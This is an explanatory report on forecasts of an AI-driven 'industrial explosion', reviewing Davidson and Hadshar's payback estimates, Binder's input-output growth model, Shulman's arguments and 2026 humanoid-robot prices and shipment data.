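# Models of Robot-Driven Industrial Growth and Their Extension to Space Resources

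## What is an industrial explosion?

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production that begins when machines can make more machines without human labour. AI-directed robots would mine ore, smelt it, machine parts and build new factories. Some of those factories would make more robots, so the industrial workforce would grow along with output. Most researchers who have estimated the pace start from output doubling about once a year, whereas industrial economies now take decades to double. No group of factories can yet reproduce itself without people.

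Some authors extend the idea to the rest of the solar system, but the best-developed growth models describe industry on Earth. The arguments for expansion into space are separate and shorter, often only a paragraph or two long.

### Who made the estimates

The term appears in two 2025 publications from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) briefly discuss the idea as one of many consequences of AI that can do research. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published two months later, is devoted to it and aims to describe how the process would unfold and estimate how fast robots could multiply at the start and at the limits of technology. Davidson and Hadshar published it as a "rough research note" to get feedback, and warn that they are less confident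 in its methods and conclusions.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed calculation. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he first estimates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed the same. He relies mainly on US input-output tables, which are national accounts of what each industry buys from the others. Part 2 covers the years that today's economy would need to change over, and Part 3 covers better production methods. He also wrote a shorter essay for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

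Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described much of this picture earlier, in interviews. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he reasoned from physical limits, asking how many robots and artificial minds Earth's energy supply could run if machines were as efficient as human bodies and brains.

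The literature is small, and its authors know each other's work. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill estimate that the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention given to the parallel idea of an intelligence explosion. Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series and lists Davidson and Hadshar's figure among the estimates that match his own result. The methods differ, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers didn't know each other's work.

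### Why more factories add little today

Suppose a town has 1,000 machinists, each with a lathe. If the town buys another 1,000 lathes, output hardly rises, because nobody is free to run them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to the whole economy, where machines have so far needed people alongside them, so the number of people limits output as machines accumulate.

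Binder sees the effect in how the United States uses its output. Americans consume about four-fifths of it, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. He writes that building more factories "is not useful" without workers to staff them. This is slightly overstated, because giving each worker more equipment does raise output, as when an excavator replaces shovels, but each addition raises it by less than the one before.

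A robot worker removes the limit because a factory can make it. Binder treats the chips and motors that replace a human worker as capital goods, like the lathe. If the town's next 1,000 lathes arrive with 1,000 robot machinists, and if steel and electricity keep pace, output doubles, and the town can invest part of the larger output in more lathes and robots. An economy that builds its own workers can therefore grow by building more of them, without new science. In standard theory, a rich economy can keep growing quickly only through new ideas, but Binder argues that this assumes workers can't be manufactured.

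Computers have not had this effect already because, Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview, they have done only a small share of the economy's tasks. The world does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did when clerks worked as human "computers", but the value of that arithmetic has not risen a billionfold because the other inputs it depends on have not grown as fast. By contrast, when a country's population doubles, its output tends to double or more once buildings and equipment catch up, because people can do every kind of work.

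The argument therefore requires robots that are more like extra people than extra calculators. The models include this by assuming full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task needed to reproduce the industrial economy. Binder notes that whether machines can replace babysitters or lawyers doesn't affect the growth rate, because those jobs are outside that economy. He also thinks that a few missing industrial tasks would matter less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a best case, because it assumes that all those people could learn the remaining task and would want to do it.

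Binder argues that full automation is technologically achievable, but offers no measurements to show it. An AI able to do every job that people do remotely, including mechanical engineering and animation, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot requires. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so existing hardware can do skilled physical work when it is controlled competently. This is good evidence that control has been the missing part, but weaker evidence about cost and the range of tasks machines could do, because, as Binder says, remote operation was economical only where a person could not be present.

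### Growth rate and doubling time

Most of the estimates come as a growth rate or as a doubling time, the time in which a quantity doubles. Converting one into the other takes one line. A quantity that grows continuously at rate *g* per year multiplies by *e*^(*gt*) in *t* years. It has doubled when *e*^(*gt*) = 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*.

One of the central results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is a growth rate of 0.59 a year, at which output doubles in about 1.2 years (0.693 / 0.59). Output grows by about 80% in a year at this rate, rather than 59%, because growth compounds within the year. If the rate held for a decade, output would be about 365 times larger. For comparison, Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), puts the recent doubling time of national economies at roughly 30 years. At that rate, about 0.023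 a year, an economy grows by about a quarter in a decade.

Doubling times also depend on what is counted. Davidson and Hadshar count physical actuators, meaning robots and any other machines that move or shape things. Binder tracks the output of a whole industrial economy. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the two measures can diverge widely at first, because robots will start out far fewer than human workers. If robots did 1% of physical work, doubling their number would add only 1% to the labour available. A robot doubling time is therefore a poor guide to the growth of industry as a whole until robots do most of the work.

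Neither measure is gross domestic product (GDP). Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because, he argues, goods made by machines that were themselves made by machines would become so cheap that today's prices would lose their meaning. A forecast that physical output will double every year is therefore not a forecast of 100% GDP growth, and comparing it with economists' GDP forecasts requires some care.

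### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages, with the caveat that people may choose to stop at any point.

**AI-directed human labour.** AI at first improves the work of people. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch what they do and advise them in real time. The same data would let it redesign whole production processes and coordinate large projects. All this needs only better thinking and no better robots, so it could come early. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They get there by multiplying three factors:

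| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workers perform like the best | about 2 |
| Ordinary firms perform like the best | about 3 |
| People who did cognitive work move to manual work | about 2 |

The first two factors come from studies of how much workers and firms differ today. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the average produced about 1.6 times the average. Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, but a top firm's lead presumably comes partly from its good workers, so tenfold looks high. Whatever the right number, the gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently. After that, output again depends on the number of workers.

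**Fully autonomous robot factories.** The feedback loop closes when robots can build more robots without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks they do relatively best until robots are better at everything. They think it is technically possible because human bodies can already do the physical work, and evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of performance. Early robots might specialise in making more robots because that would be the most profitable work.

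The phrase "self-replicating robots" can mislead, because Davidson and Hadshar expect a whole set of factories to replicate, not any single robot. Some machines in the set make parts for other machines, which make parts for others again, until the set has produced everything it contains. MacAskill and Moorhouse list some of what belongs in it: mines, parts makers, robot assembly, new factories and power plants, and the chips for the AI that controls the robots. If the set cannot make something it needs, it can grow no faster than the outside supply of that thing. For example, a robot plant that buys its chips from a human-run industry does not replicate itself, however productive it is.

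Not all the robots would look like people. Humanoid robots have an early advantage because most equipment has handles, pedals and walkways made for people. Later, it would be cheaper to redesign the equipment. Binder pictures a workforce of factory arms and self-driving excavators and cranes.

**Nanotechnology.** Large machines eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build things, and smaller ones can build faster. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves faster than big organisms do, partly because a small body has more surface for its volume and can take in material more quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect designers to keep shrinking their machines, ending with very small devices that assemble a wide range of structures almost from the atom up. For this stage they draw on the engineer K. Eric Drexler's analysis in *Nanosystems* (1992) and on the example of living things.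 This is the most speculative stage, and Binder's one-year figure does not depend on it.

### The order of the two explosions

An intelligence explosion is very fast growth of AI capability that begins when AI does AI research. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start before an industrial explosion because cognitive tasks, especially those in AI research, are easier to automate than physical ones. Cognitive tasks cover a narrower range and happen entirely on computers, where dirt and broken parts don't interfere. Documents and screen recordings also show how people do them, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

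Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to run more slowly, at least initially. One reason is that robots are currently improving more slowly than AI. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar suggest a doubling in efficiency every one to four years, based on Goldman Sachs figures for a recent fall in robot costs of 40% a year and an earlier forecast of 15–20%. Chips alone improve no faster than a middling estimate for robots, but the gains from chips and algorithms multiply, so together they double the AI work that a dollar buys in about eight months.

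The other, stronger reason is delay. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but a company that has perfected a humanoid robot still needs years to produce millions of them. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Part 2 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports this argument. It finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could, because today's industry makes too few of the machines that make machines.

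Given full automation, though, an industrial explosion may be more certain than an intelligence explosion. AI research can sustain an explosion through software alone only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress by that route at about even. Industry can grow by copying factories, which requires no discoveries, and Binder arrives at yearly doubling even while assuming no intelligence explosion. If both explosions happen, they reinforce each other, since better AI speeds up robot design and a larger industry supplies more electricity and chips.

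### Why space enters the discussion

Growth at these rates would eventually reach the planet's physical limits. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion. (MacAskill and Moorhouse write "two-billionths", apparently a slip for one part in two billion.) Industry also turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, which is another reason to expand beyond Earth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much room for both collecting sunlight and shedding heat.

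In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the others and become dominant, Davidson concludes that harnessing all the Sun's energy could raise output by a factor of about a billion, if raw materials did not run short first. He calls the whole essay speculative and tentative. The figure describes how much energy is available, not how quickly factories on the Moon or an asteroid could copy themselves. Binder's tables contain no data on that speed, because they record what industries on Earth buy from one another.

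## How do payback estimates give a doubling time of about a year?

Davidson and Hadshar base their doubling time on the payback time, which is how long machines take to produce output worth their own cost. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new equipment a year could, in principle, pay for a second factory in one year. They calculate the payback time for US manufacturing as a whole and for a humanoid robot, then adjust both results by hand. One adjustment uses their estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise output tenfold, so their doubling time depends partly on the evidence for that estimate.

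### Evidence for the tenfold gain

The factor of two for better workers has the most supporting data. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and a second study of output found that a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.9 times as much as the average worker, rather than 1.6. Only about one worker in 740 is that good. Davidson and Hadshar round up to two because AI advice might make people more productive than today's best workers, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

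The factor of three for better firms comes from three papers in which a company two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because AI could improve a firm's planning quickly but could do little about its old equipment until good robots exist.

The remaining factor, from office workers moving to manual jobs, has no source, only the statement that it "could easily be another 2X". Shulman made a much larger guess on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He put physical hand motions at perhaps 10% of all work, since even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding what to do. He concluded that a rich country could expand its manual labour about tenfold. Either way, the extra workers would need tools, and once every machine was running day and night, more people would add little.

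If the factor for extra workers stays at two, the studies' figures are consistent with a total gain of about 5 (1.6 × 1.7 × 2) to 14 (1.9 × 3.7 × 2).

### What US factories produce and what they cost

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on their estimate for manufacturing. They credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with bringing the approach to their attention.

In 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value (their sales minus what they bought from other firms) using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The payback time is 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar print both figures as billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio. Their summary table mistakenly divides value added by capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.48 per year instead of a payback time. The table's formula for the humanoid robot has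 the same mistake, but the worked calculations divide in the right order.

They then treat the two-year payback as a two-year doubling. This would be correct if factories stored their output and put it all to use after two years. But if each new machine starts work at once, growth compounds, so capital grows at *g* = 1/2.1 = 0.48 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.48, or about 1.4 years.

New factories don't start at once, however. If capital takes *L* years to build before it produces anything, today's additions come from the smaller stock that existed *L* years ago, and the growth rate for a payback time *T* becomes

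*g* = (1/*T*) × *e*^(−*gL*).

With a payback time of 2.1 years and a construction delay of one year, *g* is about 0.34 and the doubling time is 2.0 years. The delay cancels nearly all the benefit of compounding, so Davidson and Hadshar's rough answer is about right. They call construction time a "small factor" and cite Tesla's Shanghai plant, a large factory built in under a year.

The delay matters more once AI improves the factories. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They start from the tenfold gain, where better workers and better firms multiply to six, and reduce six to between two and four because building new factories quickly is hard. Nobody has measured this. If better management shortens the payback time but construction still takes a year, the effect on doubling is smaller:

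| Payback time | Doubling time, no delay | Doubling time, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 years (2022 figures) | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.0 year (AI halves it) | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.5 years (AI quarters it) | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |

So a doubling time of "roughly 1 year or less" is a fair reading of the method if AI management brings a three- or fourfold improvement, or if it also shortens construction.

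Several other costs are missing. Factories wear out, and if a tenth of the capital needed replacing each year, the 1.4-year figure would rise to about 1.8. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, which Binder's model does count, and it excludes robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and expect robots to cost less than that. They think running factories around the clock would more than offset the cost of the robots. That is plausible for plants that close at night, but steelworks and chip factories already run through the night.

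### A robot that pays for itself

For the humanoid estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that robots "drop from the sky tomorrow", able to do any physical task a person can and costing what today's robots cost. The steps are:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of a US manual worker | about $40,000 a year | Salary data |
| Robots work day and night | × 3 | Assumes almost no downtime |
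| Robots outperform the average worker | × 2 | One study of differences between workers |
| Value of a robot's work | about $240,000 a year | Arithmetic |
| Cost of a robot | about $100,000 | A choice within a range of $30,000–150,000 |
| Payback time | about 5 months | Arithmetic |
| Building new factories, and building them fast | lengthens it to 1–2 years | Mostly judgement |
| No human cognitive labour to pay for | halves it, to about 1 year or less | An assumed cost share |

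Depending on the robot's price alone, the payback time ranges from six weeks to seven and a half months. The factor of two for performance is also uncertain. In the study it is based on, a worker one standard deviation above the median produces twice as much as the median worker, and a worker three standard deviations above produces 25 times as much. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1.6 and 1.9 that Davidson and Hadshar use for the tenfold gain, which come from studies of mostly manual jobs.

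A larger problem is that $40,000 is a price employers pay partly because workers are scarce, so a robot could earn the same only while robots were scarce too. Shulman acknowledges this on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that financial and physical returns will "diverge" and that he uses wages only as a first step towards estimating physical replication times.

The adjustment for new factories is the most important one. The price of a $100,000 robot includes a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building and machines over perhaps ten years. If the robot population has to double in one year, the owner must recover the full cost of a new factory from one year's robots, so the charge rises tenfold. For a two-year doubling, it rises fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar say two years would work because a robot produces six times as much in two years as in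 five months. The correct figure is 4.8, slightly less than the fivefold increase in cost.

The slip does little harm, because the factory accounts for only part of a robot's price. How large a part matters a great deal, though, and they don't say. If the share is *s*, a robot covers the higher cost in *D* years when

240 × *D* = 100 × (1 − *s* + 10*s*/*D*).

If the factory makes up 10% of the cost, *D* is about 0.9 years. It rises to 1.1 years at 20%, 1.6 at 50% and 2.0 at 100%. The estimated range of one to two years therefore covers almost every possible share, but a robot maker's financial accounts could narrow it a lot.

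They also argue that building factories faster is expensive. A factory now takes one or two years to build, and they say that doubling in five months would require building one in weeks, a 50-fold speed-up. It isn't clear why construction would have to be that fast. Finishing a factory in two and a half months, half the doubling time, would require a five- to tenfold speed-up, which is still far beyond normal practice. They expect faster construction to raise costs greatly but don't estimate by how much.

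The final halving looks generous. It assumes that "half the cost of robot construction is currently human cognitive labour", but in the manufacturing estimate, all human labour, including manual work, makes up roughly half the cost.

Davidson and Hadshar's conclusions vary somewhat. The main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". They also mention in the appendix that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. These examples show how fast people can expand production of something they badly want, but those industries grew by drawing workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy. An industrial system that has to reproduce all its own inputs could not do that.

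### How Shulman gets to months

Shulman made a partly similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast two years earlier. A $50,000 robot that did the work of top factory workers around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, and would pay for itself within months. He also allowed for a tenfold rise in capital costs if everything had to double in a year.

He then assumes that the technology improves, whereas Davidson and Hadshar hold it at today's level for their initial estimate. He argues that mass production, better designs and no longer paying for human thinking could cut costs "10 fold and better", bringing the $50,000 robot down to perhaps $5,000. This saving offsets the higher capital cost, and he concludes that the number of robots would double in less than a year at first and then in months.

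If the robot's work is worth $300,000 a year and we pessimistically treat its whole cost as factory cost spread over ten years, the same reasoning gives about 1.3 years without the assumed saving and about five months with it. Shulman gives reasons for expecting a tenfold saving, but no data on how much of it would come before the rapid growth and how much would result from that growth.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also applies the payback argument to chips and energy. An AI chip that cost $30,000 and did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. Chip factories are expensive, but TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and $70 billion of revenue. To recover the full value of that plant in one year on top of its revenue, TSMC would have to charge about 2.4 times as much, and an AI chip whose price rose by the same factor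 would still pay for itself in a month. The calculation assumes that wages stay at $100 an hour while the supply of artificial workers grows very rapidly. The robot estimate has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

Shulman can estimate the doubling time for energy without using prices. He starts from the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. He says this can be about two-thirds of a year for thin-film solar panels in equatorial deserts. Building the panel factories quickly would lengthen it. He expects solar technology to improve roughly another tenfold, which gives him an energy doubling time of about one month. But a tenth of two-thirds of a year is about three and a half weeks, which leaves very little of that month to produce the energy for building the extra factories. He suggests that manufacturers could use somewhat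 less energy at the start by making panels that don't last as long.

An ordinary growth model gives a much longer doubling time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes work by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, in which a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 leads to economic growth of 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. By Davidson and Hadshar's arithmetic, the same robot would pay for itself in about two weeks. Growth is probably much slower than this payback time suggests because robots also need factories, tools and power, and because people in such a model consume part of what the economy produces.

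### Robot prices and production in late 2026

Humanoid robots now sell for much less than $100,000. The Chinese company Unitree's G1 starts at $13,500, according to the Russian news report *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026). At that price, the payback formula gives a payback time of 20 days. In November, Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reported that PrimeBOT, a newer Chinese company, sells its personal robots from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000).

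But the G1 couldn't do the work the formula assumes. It is 127 cm tall, weighs 35 kg and runs for about two hours on a battery. PrimeBOT sells to consumers. Larger machines cost more. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* (2026) cites a Bank of America projection that the cost of components for an average Chinese humanoid will halve to under $17,000 by the end of the decade, which implies about $34,000 today before assembly and profit. Xataka also quotes the founder of LinkerBot, which makes robotic hands, who estimates that only a few thousand of some 20,000 humanoids installed last year did real work and that most of the others were for entertainment. The most encouraging evidence for the threefold gain from continuous working comes from a tablet factory where eight robots loaded and sorted devices around the clock, but only for six days.

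Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. Smart Analytics Global put the worldwide total at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, with some 60,000 expected for the full year (GDN Online, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026). The counts may differ because the sources define humanoids differently.

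Shipments are doubling about every six months, according to Smart Analytics Global's figures. This is faster than any of the initial estimates for self-replicating robots, but people staff the factories and the industry is tiny. Company milestones can mislead even more. AgiBot, the largest producer, went from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in three months, a milestone AGIBOT (2026) announced on 30 March. It reached 15,000 in June and, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), 20,000 by September. The second doubling took twice as long as the first because AgiBot was making a steady 5,000 or so a quarter. PrimeBOT's total doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in 14 days, for similar reasons.

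Converting existing industry could greatly increase robot production before robots had to build any factories. Shulman notes that carmakers produce over 60 million vehicles a year, and that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. That is about 17,000 times the 60,000 expected for 2026. 80,000 Hours gives a more cautious range of 100 million to a billion.

A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots would take 10 to 20 years, because factories take time to build. Growing from one robot to 100 million takes about 27 doublings, so even this seemingly slow timeline implies a doubling every four and a half to nine months. The disagreement with the fast estimates is largely about the starting point. The Asterisk estimate begins with a single prototype,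 whereas Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time applies once robots can already do all the physical work.

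## What do input-output tables say about the fastest possible growth?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder uses US input-output tables to calculate that a fully automated economy with today's production methods could double its output every 9 to 14 months. He follows purchases between about 400 industries, so a factory can expand only as fast as the steelworks, power stations and mines that supply it. The payback estimates, by contrast, treated manufacturing as a single block or began with the price of one robot.

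Binder is looking for the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate it, and the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result for the method, but the economy was run by humans and growing at an ordinary pace.

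### The equation

An industry's output has only a few possible uses. Other industries use some of it up, as a steelworks uses coal. Some replaces worn-out equipment, and some becomes additional equipment. Households and foreign buyers take the rest, which Binder sets to zero to find the maximum rate. He then needs four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Output of each industry, in dollars a year | Steel output |
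| *A* | Current inputs an industry uses up per dollar of output | Coal and electricity per dollar of steel |
| *B* | Stock of equipment and buildings it must hold per dollar of yearly output | Furnaces per dollar of steel |
| *D* | Equipment and buildings it must replace each year, per dollar of output | Replacement furnaces |

Here *x* is a list with one number for each industry, while *A*, *B* and *D* are tables with a row for each product and a column for each industry that uses it. If everything grows at the same rate *g*, each industry must add *g* times its existing capital every year. So

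*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

In words, output equals the inputs used up, plus replacements for worn-out capital, plus new capital. Moving the first two terms to the left gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is what the economy has left over each year, and the right side is what growth at rate *g* requires. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. We have to find the growth rate and the mix of industries together, because most rates would leave some industry short of supplies. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that one rate works without any industry having to produce a negative amount, and no other mix can sustain a faster one.

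### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.1 units of machines and 0.2 units of power, and making one unit of power uses up 0.1 units of machines. For each unit it makes per year, the machine industry must hold 1 unit of machines, and the power industry must hold 3. The machines they hold don't wear out.

If this economy makes 100 machines a year, it needs 20 units of power. Machine-making uses up 10 of the machines and power generation uses up 2, which leaves 88. The existing stock is 100 machines in machine-making and 60 in power, or 160 altogether. The stock can therefore grow at a rate of 88/160 = 0.55 a year, and output doubles in 1.26 years. Of the 88 new machines, 55 go to machine-making and 33 to power, so the two industries grow at the same rate.

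If power needs 6 machines per unit instead of 3, the stock rises to 220 machines, growth falls to 88/220 = 0.40 a year, and doubling takes 1.7 years. The machine industry itself hasn't changed, but growth is slower because supplying its power takes more machines.

Wear is simple to include in the calculation. In the first version, if a tenth of the 160 machines wore out each year, 16 of the 88 new machines would be replacements and growth would be 72/160 = 0.45.

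### The American data

Binder's purchase data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set. His model includes only the 398 categories that the bureau lists both as a product and as an industry, which is why the count differs from the 402 in his essay for general readers. The capital data cover only about 70 broader industry groups, so each of the 398 industries takes the capital intensity of its group. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms rely on, bringing the total capital stock to about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures 2–4%.

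The result depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs, because a press that runs twice as long makes twice as many parts. Binder considers four cases. In the first, plants run as they do now. "Full production" means no idle machines during the hours that plants already staff. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last case is 168 hours a week with no stops of any kind. The growth rates per year are:

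| | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With higher mining and energy costs too | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags too | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time for the row above, in years | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Cutting tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool, so nobody could reach the 168-hour figure, though robots might get closer than human shift crews do. He also assumes that machines age at the same rate however much they are used. If they wore out in proportion to use, the free-labour rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the emergency case and 9 in the 168-hour case.

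At current hours, Davidson and Hadshar's ratio for US manufacturing gives 0.48 a year without delay. Binder gets 0.61, even though he subtracts wear and includes the mines and power stations, probably because he can choose the mix of industries. His fastest-growing economy does a lot of construction, which uses many workers and fairly little equipment, and workers are free in this row.

### Robots and computing in place of workers

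To price labour, Binder adds two industries to the 398. One makes robot bodies, using a blend of what the machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment industries buy. The other runs data centres and sells computing to everyone else, including users of robots, because the robots' control software runs in the data centres.

In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000. Because it works all week, it replaces about four full-time employees, who would cost roughly $280,000 a year. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. The estimate of 130 workers is based on Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second would plausibly match a human brain.

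These costs lower the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. Binder then assumes that robot bodies cost ten times as much and that replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. The emergency rate drops to 0.46, a doubling time of 1.5 years, and the rate at current hours drops to 0.33, a doubling time of 2.1 years. Binder writes in his essay for general readers that a tenfold cost increase would not significantly affect growth, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of about two-fifths. The economy would still grow far faster than any economy does today, however.

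Tenfold may also be too small an increase to test for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing as in the central case, the $425,000 server would replace little more than one worker, and machine labour would no longer be cheap. In the comments on Part 1, Binder (posting as djbinder) agrees that a thousandfold cost could slow growth considerably, but he expects the slowdown to be short because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

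### Mining costs and construction lags

Fast growth would push mines and wells into poorer deposits. Binder represents this by doubling the capital that extraction needs, and the doubling also stands in for the cost of replacing fossil fuels. In the emergency case, this lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, mostly because of oil and gas rather than metals.

Production lags reduce growth rather more. A production lag is the delay between committing materials and getting useful output from what is built with them, like the construction delay in the payback estimates. Binder accounts for it by multiplying each capital requirement by *e*^(*gL*), the factor by which the economy grows during a lag of *L* years. The growth rate *g* now appears on both sides of the equation, so he guesses it, solves for a new value and repeats until the two agree. In the two-sector economy, a half-year lag on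 every machine reduces growth from 0.55 to 0.44.

In the full model, without the mining adjustment, lags of six months for structures and about one month for equipment reduce the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.66. If structures took two years, the rate would be 0.48.

These lags are shorter than construction times because builders use materials gradually. The first steel may arrive a year before the factory opens, but the last arrives just before, so the average wait is about half the building time. A six-month lag therefore means a one-year build, which is at the fast end of today's usual range. Binder thinks robot crews could plausibly finish in three to six months, so his main figures assume slower construction than that.

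When he includes both mining costs and lags, he gets growth of 0.59 a year at emergency utilisation and 0.95 with every plant running around the clock. Both figures assume that nobody consumes anything. The more people consumed, the slower growth would be.

### Other countries

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation at current hours for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among the results he trusts, Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France the highest, at 0.68. The average is 0.54. He excludes Ireland, at 1.14, because multinational companies book profits there, which makes its output look too large relative to its factories. He also excludes the United Kingdom, at 0.92, because its capital data appear faulty.

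The United States is exactly average here, so the fast growth isn't due to anything unusual about its industry. But all these countries use similar technology and keep their accounts in similar ways. If automating a factory involves costs that don't appear in national accounts, all 18 results will be too high. China, the most important manufacturing country, is also missing. Binder told a commenter that he couldn't find reliable Chinese data but would expect somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour.

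### The years before maximum growth

An economy can grow at the Von Neumann rate only with a particular mix of industries, which is very different from today's. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder first estimates the length of the transition with a very simple model. Investors put a fraction *s* of today's GDP each year into a robot sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If a dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital, the new sector becomes as large as today's economy after

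*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years.

The initial investment has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time, which depends on it only logarithmically. Investing 13% of GDP, which is what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, gives a doubling in about five years. Investing 0.1% of GDP gives one in about twelve.

He then models the transition, industry by industry. An imaginary planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, while keeping consumption and net exports at today's levels. The best plan is to build up the machine-making industries first, whatever the planner ultimately wants to produce. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a driver who detours to reach a fast road.

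Energy output is Binder's preferred measure of progress, since everything requires energy. Without lags, and with robots and computing at their central cost, it grows as follows:

| Energy output | Years, current hours | Years, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With plausible construction lags, the first doubling at emergency hours takes about four years instead of 2.4. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy is slower because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the economy can't make the machines any sooner.

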